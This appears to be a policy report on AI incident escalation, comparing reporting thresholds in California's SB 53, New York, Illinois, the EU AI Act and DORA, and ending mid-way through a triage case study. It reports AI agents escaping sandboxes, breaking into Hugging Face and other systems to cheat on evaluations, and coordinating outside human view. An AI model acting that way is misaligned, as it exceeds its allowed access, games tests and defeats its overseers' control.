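# Escalation triggers and independent review after harm from released AI systems

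## What escalation and review mean for a released AI system

Escalation means passing a case to people with more authority, expertise or independence than those who first received it. Review is the examination that follows. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have long had procedures for both, and governments and AI companies are now building them for AI systems that the public already uses. Testing before release is not enough. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that audits before release may not prevent every incident, that new capabilities can emerge afterwards, and that a general-purpose model works in so many settings that its harms take many forms.

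An AI incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set. Someone has to notice it, judge how serious it is, choose who will investigate and decide whether the system stays in use meanwhile. The natural order of steps is signal, triage, trigger, escalation, interim measure, review, finding, correction and resumption, though real cases skip steps or return to earlier ones.

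Official guidance covers incident reporting better than what comes after it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published a common format for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds that format from 29 criteria and expressly leaves out what a developer or regulator should do after the report arrives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from response, the work of containing the problem and recovering from it. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

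### From signal to resumption

In an invented case, a company runs a chatbot with several million users, and one Monday it ships an update to make the chatbot warmer. In an ordinary week, the company logs about 40 separate reports of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to someone talking about self-harm. In the second week after the update, it logs 70. A plausible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm among the malfunctions that can lead to an incident.

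The 70 reports are the signal, though signals can also come from a hospital, a journalist, an automatic filter or an engineer reading logs. During triage, staff merge duplicates, check that the company's own chatbot was involved and sort the rest by severity. They end up with 58 separate cases, three of which describe a suicide attempt. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme for deciding which incidents need an international response. Its three outcomes are to escalate, alert others or discard. A company's triage staff need a similar scheme, including an honest way to discard reports.

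A threshold is the value or condition at which a rule requires an action, and a trigger is the rule that joins the threshold to that action. Suppose the company's rule is that 50 or more separate reports in a week go to the head of safety within 24 hours. The threshold is 50, and the trigger is the whole rule. Choosing 50 rather than 45 or 55 may be hard to justify. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), a survey of official definitions, notes that severity terms without numbers risk being vague and subjective, while numbers can force an arbitrary choice.

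The head of safety now has the case but probably cannot settle it alone. They may lack the power to withdraw a product, they are unlikely to be a psychiatrist, and they may answer to the executive who approved the update. So the case goes to a senior executive, to clinicians and to someone outside the product team.

While these people work, the company needs an interim measure, which is a restriction on the chatbot that applies during the review. It could restore the previous version for everyone, only for minors, or only in long conversations. It has to choose with little evidence, because waiting for good evidence would defeat the purpose, and the choice implies no verdict on the update. Restoring the old version also has drawbacks, since some users may have been better off with the warmer chatbot and the old version may have faults of its own.

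A review body is a group outside the product team that examines a case and issues findings, advice or a binding decision. It could be a company's internal safety board, a regulator or a panel of outside experts. In the invented case, it compares conversations from before and after the update and runs both versions on the same prompts. It also checks for ordinary explanations, such as a television programme prompting people to report conversations they would otherwise have ignored, or the company moving the report button that week. If the body cannot answer these questions through routine review, the next step is a deep review, which is a full examination of the system, the developer's safeguards and its records.

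Suppose the body finds that the new version agreed with expressions of hopelessness more often than the old one, mostly in long conversations, and that publicity explains some, but not most, of the rise in reports. The company still has to choose a remedy. It could keep the old version, cap the length of conversations or retrain the new version. In this example it chooses to retrain, which is one form of deployment correction (a change to a released model's availability or behaviour).

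Resumption is the decision to lift the interim measure, and it needs its own test. If the company first gives the corrected version to a tenth of its users, it should expect only about four reports a week from them even if nothing is wrong, so a quiet first week would be very weak evidence that the correction worked.

### What counts as an incident

People were harmed in the invented case, so most definitions would cover it. Definitions differ on whether to include cases where nobody is harmed. Perset and colleagues found that some frameworks count actual harm, some potential harm and some both. Aviation rules in the United States and the European Union, for example, define an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations".

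The OECD's experts at first planned four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. In their example, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at an intersection but circumstance, rather than a safety measure, prevents harm, that is a near miss. If it hurts someone, that is an incident. The experts later merged near misses into the hazard category because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close enough to causing an incident.

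*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and because the definition covers a "series of events", small incidents can add up to a serious one. Both points matter for the chatbot, where individual reports may not look serious.

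Unlike the OECD, Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. Suppose the chatbot encourages an overdose, but the user happens to put the phone down before the reply appears. Under the OECD definition, this is a hazard, so a company required to report only incidents would not have to report it. Under Wei and Heim's definition, it is an incident, and the same company would have to report it. The broad meaning of near miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so, fits either scheme.

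The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered events that "might have led or might lead" to death or serious damage to health, but the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 covers only events that directly or indirectly lead to these harms.

In the United States, whether an event counts as an incident can depend on whether the AI system is the target or the cause of the harm. Raunak and Cihon propose two working definitions. The one for attacks on AI systems includes "imminent" jeopardy, while the one for misuse or malfunction requires that harm occurred. An attack about to expose a chatbot's stored conversations would therefore count, but a conversation that nearly ended in self-harm would not.

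AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fit neither case well. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. Raunak and Cihon's definition for attacks, for example, refers to jeopardy "without lawful authority", but an agent that deletes a customer's files with valid credentials has that authority. NIST has since listed updating its incident response guidelines as an area for future work in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI.

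### Observed harm and tested capability

In AI policy, "threshold" also commonly means a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, measured before release, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this, with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings in areas such as offensive hacking and biological threats.

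Such a threshold concerns what a model could do, while the thresholds that start an escalation after release concern what it has done, or nearly done, in use. A model can meet either kind without meeting the other. The chatbot in the invented case became more agreeable without necessarily gaining any dangerous ability, so it would have passed tests for hacking and biology. A model above a capability threshold might run for years behind good safeguards and hurt nobody. Gomez and colleagues note that developers may well spot a risk in testing, but that the question of escalation, which is the subject here, arises when they see it in live use.

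### Why AI releases are unusual

A developer that hosts a model on servers it controls can change the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it on any day, for every user at once. A sharp change date is a good clue for a review, as it was with the chatbot. But by the time a family complains, the version their relative used may no longer be running, and nobody can test it unless the developer kept a copy.

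One model also has many uses, such as helping with homework, writing software and answering patients' questions inside another company's product. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications rely on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can cause many of them to fail together. This breadth also makes withdrawal more disruptive, since taking the chatbot away from people at risk of self-harm may mean taking it away from programmers too.

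*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information for monitoring a released model into three kinds: data on where the model has been integrated and how much it is used, data on how people use the applications, and data on impacts and incidents. For a hosted chatbot, the developer holds most of the usage data, including the conversations themselves, so a review body depends on the company under review for its main evidence. But the developer may not see what happened after a conversation, which a hospital or a family does see. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which healthcare staff were the most frequent source of newly identified incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also added some. For AI, NIST lists evidence collection and the split of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

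All of this assumes a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and the developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

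| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | User reports and the developer's own logs | Outside reports; the developer has no logs |
| Interim measure | Restore the old version or restrict access | Stop offering the download; existing copies keep running |
| Review | Needs records from the developer | Outsiders can test the weights, but may lack the conversations |
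| Correction | The developer changes the model for all users | The developer publishes a fix that others may ignore |

Had the invented chatbot been an open-weight model, the review body would also have had to ask whose model it was examining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. Further training on ordinary data can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers still has a host's controls, but only over its own copy.

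### False alarms and missed cases

Any trigger can fire when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to fire when something is (a missed case). For a given stream of reports, moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other.

The invented chatbot shows how steep the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes can be. If the true average is 40 reports a week and reports arrive independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. A threshold of 50 will then produce a false alarm in about 7 percent of weeks, or three to four times a year. Raising the threshold to 60 cuts that to roughly one false alarm in ten years. But if an update raises the average by 30 percent, to 52, the count in any given week has about a 63 percent chance of reaching 50 and only about a 15 percent chance of reaching 60. With the higher threshold,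 the company could easily go a month without noticing the change. Real reports also cluster after news coverage, which makes false alarms more common than this calculation suggests.

The Frontier Model Forum worries mostly about false alarms. It argues that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to spot. Its members are among the companies that would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. The point about volume is still valid, because a team that investigates three or four false alarms a year will start to assume the next alarm is false too.

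Gomez and colleagues describe a harder case, in which harm is continuous, has no start date, and is spread across a very large population. A rule that triggers escalation whenever such harm is present will do so permanently, which makes escalation meaningless, but excluding this harm from the rule leaves a serious risk unnoticed.

How many false alarms and missed cases to accept depends on what the trigger starts. If crossing the threshold only means that a clinician reads the reports, a false alarm takes up an afternoon and the threshold can be low. If it means withdrawing the chatbot from millions of people, the company will want more evidence first. A sensible design therefore has more than one threshold, say 50 reports for a closer look and 60 for restoring the old version. A company that adjusts its triggers by experience will tend to set them too high, because it sees the meetings and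 annoyance that false alarms cause, while a missed case may leave no trace in its records.

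## Reporting thresholds in current law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each set a legal threshold for reporting serious AI incidents. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test environment, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), so the duty to report in the US comes mostly from state law. Under the three state laws, a company must report an incident that crosses the threshold, and a state agency must review the report. The reporting provisions do not require the company to restrict the system in the meantime.

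### The rules and their dates

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

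The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a later start date, January 2028, for published safety frameworks and independent audits. The section on incident reports has no such delay.

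The EU AI Act has two reporting routes, and both rely on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). Article 73 applies to providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines in days for these reports.

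Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Article 73 has had little practical effect so far, because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

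| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
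| RAISE Act, New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | Amended in March 2026; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois act | The same four kinds | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general; 24-hour notice as in California | Applies from January 2027 |
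| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Waits on the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force |
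| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | AI Office | Voluntary; applies to signatories |

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so serious harm to one person's health is enough.

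The European deadlines in the table are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Code calls for signatories to send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

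### How SB 53 uses 50 people and $1 billion

The two best-known figures in SB 53 come from its definition of "catastrophic risk", which the definition of a reportable incident then borrows. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

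- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The test has two parts, the size of the harm and the model's conduct. A factory fire that killed 60 people because a frontier model gave poor maintenance advice would meet the first part but probably not the second.

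A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

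The numerical thresholds apply directly only to catastrophic harm. On the natural reading, a cyberattack by a model that seriously injures 51 people is reportable as catastrophic harm, but one that injures 50 is not. Incidents involving stolen model weights or loss of control are reportable if they injure even one person.

An incident in which nobody is hurt can qualify in two ways. One is property damage above $1 billion. New York and Illinois exclude falls in share value from that sum, so a stock market reaction to an AI breach could not help meet the threshold. The other is deception of the developer, which requires no damage, but the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of an event on the scale of 50 people hurt or $1 billion in damage. The definition does not specify how much higher the risk must be to count as "materially" higher.

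The 24-hour duty covers only a critical safety incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. A model that has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone for the first time does not yet fit the loss-of-control category, which requires an injury. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described above, the 24-hour duty does not clearly apply.

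The American and European definitions would treat the invented chatbot case, with its three reports of suicide attempts, very differently. It is very unlikely to be a critical safety incident under SB 53, since the chatbot stayed under its developer's control and did none of the things the law lists. Under Article 3(49), serious harm to one user's health would qualify if the chatbot led to it, even indirectly. If the underlying model were classed as having systemic risk, its provider would have to report the incident. A provider that had signed the Code would have 15 days to do so, or 10 if a user died. The Code also requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists no equivalent among SB 53's catastrophic risks.

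### When the clock starts

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists California's longer reporting window among the main differences between the California and New York laws. The event that starts the clock may matter as much as the number of days. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a developer could argue that it has discovered a critical safety incident only once its own investigation confirms it. New York and Illinois start the clock when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which will usually be earlier.

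Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A reporting deadline that starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred runs during such an investigation, provided that the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

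All three states require every frontier developer to report, but New York and Illinois penalize only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to do so. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must therefore report but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. A developer that has not used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model has no duty to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to this computing threshold in the New York law because it doesn't account for what an agent can do with its tools or where it is deployed.

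### The Hugging Face breach under each law

The first prominent test of these definitions came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement.

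This was a control incident, meaning that AI agents, without being told to, took significant actions that broke their operator's limits. OpenAI disclosed it publicly, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the definition clearly supports that conclusion. The agents' conduct looks much like two of the items on the catastrophic-risk list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The loss-of-control category does not apply because it requires a death or injury. The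 model-weights category would not apply for the same reason, even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.

Deception of the developer is the closest fit, though it is less clear whether it applies. Agents that leave a sandbox to cheat on an evaluation have defeated a control, but that is not necessarily deception. The answer would depend on whether they hid their activity from OpenAI's monitoring or gave false accounts of it. The exception for tests might not help the company, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had not set out to make its models attack an outside platform. A regulator would then have to decide whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because agents able to break into one company might break into a more dangerous target. California's position implies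 that at least one of these conditions was not met.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but the result would probably have been the same if they had been, since both copy California's four categories almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it applies only to events that meet the definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' reporting threshold.

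OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. The relevant duty under the AI Act was Article 55, because Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the market and the breach involved general-purpose models in a laboratory test. It is unclear whether Article 55 required a report. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, as it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

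The breach could still have been reportable under the fundamental-rights category. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an intrusion that exposed Europeans' data might qualify. However, Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could also argue that an internal test is out of scope.

The Code of Practice is much clearer. Its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. OpenAI is a signatory. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission has also said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The voluntary code and the guidance therefore covered an event that was hard to fit within the harm-based definitions in binding law.

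After OpenAI notified the AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, while California's attorney general issued a subpoena, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). Authorities can evidently investigate an event that a developer was not clearly obliged to report, but they have to learn of it first. Here they had OpenAI's own disclosure. After Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

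### The dispute over amending SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

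That wording differs usefully from the existing definition because it does not require an injury, and the word "could" covers near misses. It would fit the Hugging Face breach well, but it would not cover an agent that broke only into its own developer's systems, because no third party would be involved.

The breach fell outside SB 53 more because it caused no injury than because of the stage of development at which it occurred, so the emphasis on training and evaluation is less relevant to the gap. The law's definition of catastrophic risk already covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe the request as centred on a duty to monitor. If the legislature added that duty without changing the definition of a critical safety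 incident, a developer could detect another such breach and still not have to report it to the state.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours for certain incidents, such as a covered model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face breach might well have met that test, although people could still have disputed whether it demonstrably increased the risk.

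The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered autonomous behaviour that gave evidence of increased risk, until the March 2026 amendment substituted California's categories. SB 53 was also narrowed before enactment, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened it. The present threshold is therefore partly a product of political bargaining, and its figures deserve less deference than figures derived from incident data would.

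There is still a serious case for keeping thresholds high. The California Legislature gave one reason in the law's findings, which say that the state should follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance also costs money, and OpenAI said that its own tighter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that large companies may be able to absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. On this view, OpenAI's request could help it keep its lead over competitors while also protecting the public.

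Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that if lawmakers define which models the laws cover too broadly, relatively benign models will face unnecessary regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an evidence dilemma. If policymakers act too soon, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

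These arguments are stronger against a duty to monitor or to rebuild security than against a duty to report. A report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, which limits the embarrassment of filing one. The main drawback of a lower reporting threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum raises, is that a large number of minor reports can hide the important ones. Breakouts that reach another company's systems do not yet seem common enough to cause that problem, but a definition covering every failed attempt might cause it.

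The evidence dilemma is also a reason for more reporting. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, and that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If no breakout counts as a critical safety incident, the summary could leave out the events that most alarmed policymakers in 2026.

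Under California's SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This annual review does not clearly cover "critical safety incident", which is not among the listed terms.

California lawmakers introduced new AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the legislative session. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), one of them, AB 1, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they use a model internally, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach occurred. It would also let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. Federal law may obstruct such state rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International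 Studies, describes how the federal government actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would override state laws on model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

### Graded figures in financial regulation

A legislature that wants numerical thresholds has options other than one injury or 51. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, uses several lower figures in combination. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 defines when a failure of a firm's computer systems, or an attack on them, counts as a "major" incident that the firm must report.

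| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; or more than 10% of daily average transactions, by number or value |
| Duration | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting critical functions is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | Effects in two or more member states |
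| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

The regulation also has criteria for damage to a firm's reputation and for data losses, which have no numerical thresholds. An incident is generally major if it affects critical services and meets at least two criteria. Suppose a bank's payment service has 400,000 clients and a three-hour outage affects 50,000 of them. The bank must report the outage because it affected 12.5 percent of clients, above the 10 percent threshold, and lasted more than two hours. If engineers had restored the service after 90 minutes, the outage would have met only the criterion for clients, and the bank would have had no major incident to report unless a second criterion applied, such as costs above €100,000.

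This design partly addresses the problem of false alarms. Each figure is low enough to catch trouble early, and requiring a second criterion filters out many small events. Break-ins are an exception. If someone gains malicious, unauthorised access to a firm's systems, and this may lead to data losses, the incident is major without a second criterion. A financial firm in Hugging Face's position might therefore have had to report the intrusion even if nobody was injured and there was no large loss.

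DORA also counts minor incidents together as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria. SB 53, by contrast, requires its 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage to arise from a single incident.

The deadlines are much shorter than those for AI. A companion regulation requires firms to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

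DORA's numerical thresholds would need adapting for AI. A bank reports harm to its own services, and it can count its clients, downtime and costs. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran the agents but Hugging Face held most of the information about the damage, so a rule based on such figures would need reports from both companies. The exception for break-ins also has a gap. It requires the access to be "malicious", and a company could argue that an agent's access was not malicious if the agent was trying to cheat on a test and no human intended an attack.

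## Whether the criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the long version of the triage scheme mentioned earlier, sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs a joint response from several countries. It applies them to ten documented incidents and records where they broke down, which is a broader test of how well criteria work than a single missed breach.

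### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The team started with 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and other industries. It kept those that matter to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and are usable with the information available early on. An assessor works through them in this order:

1. Cause: was an AI system part of the causal chain? If not, the assessor discards the incident. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the case stays open while someone looks for more.
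2. Scope: does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use? The written criteria exclude no field.
3. Immediate triggers: has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? A single yes means escalation, even if there is no known harm.
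4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, the assessor adds up the harm from the whole group. The time limit for linking incidents is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Harm: does the harm fit one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category means escalation.
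6. Cross-border spread: is there confirmed harm in at least two jurisdictions? If so, the assessor escalates. Harm that is still spreading across borders also qualifies if containing it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Otherwise, it leads to an alert.
7. Irreversible harm: does a contained incident have permanent effects that reach other countries? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Near miss: would a narrowly avoided event have reached level 4, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If both are true, the assessor sends an alert. If not, the assessor discards the case.

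Escalation mobilises several countries, while an alert is used to share information or offer help. Discarding an incident means only that no international response is necessary, and a company or national regulator may still have considerable work to do.

### How the ten incidents fared

Each incident was checked against the criteria on paper, using public information. Some facts, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, were then varied to see what would change the outcome. The cases came from four areas of risk (manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, and hacking) and deliberately included awkward ones.

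| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code | Escalate | Harm | Level 4, with critical infrastructure compromised in several countries |
| Sexualised images of real people, made with Grok without their consent | Escalate | Cross-border spread | Investigations in 12 jurisdictions |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss | Little actual harm, but potential for level 4 or 5 |
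| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Cross-border spread | Irreversible harm from models in worldwide use |
| Coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss | One victim, but potential for severe harm at scale |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Cause | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope | Military use |
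| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | Cause | AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause |
| Russian influence campaign using AI-made content | Escalate | Harm | Level 4 to 5 across the linked incidents |
| Russian effort to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Harm | Level 4 to 5 |

The criteria worked best for incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI. In the espionage case, for example, Anthropic detected the campaign and documented how the attackers used its model.

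The Moltbook case met none of the criteria. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found they could get into the platform's database in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, credentials that software uses to log in to a service. Anyone with the tokens could have impersonated users' agents, some of which had access to payment tools.

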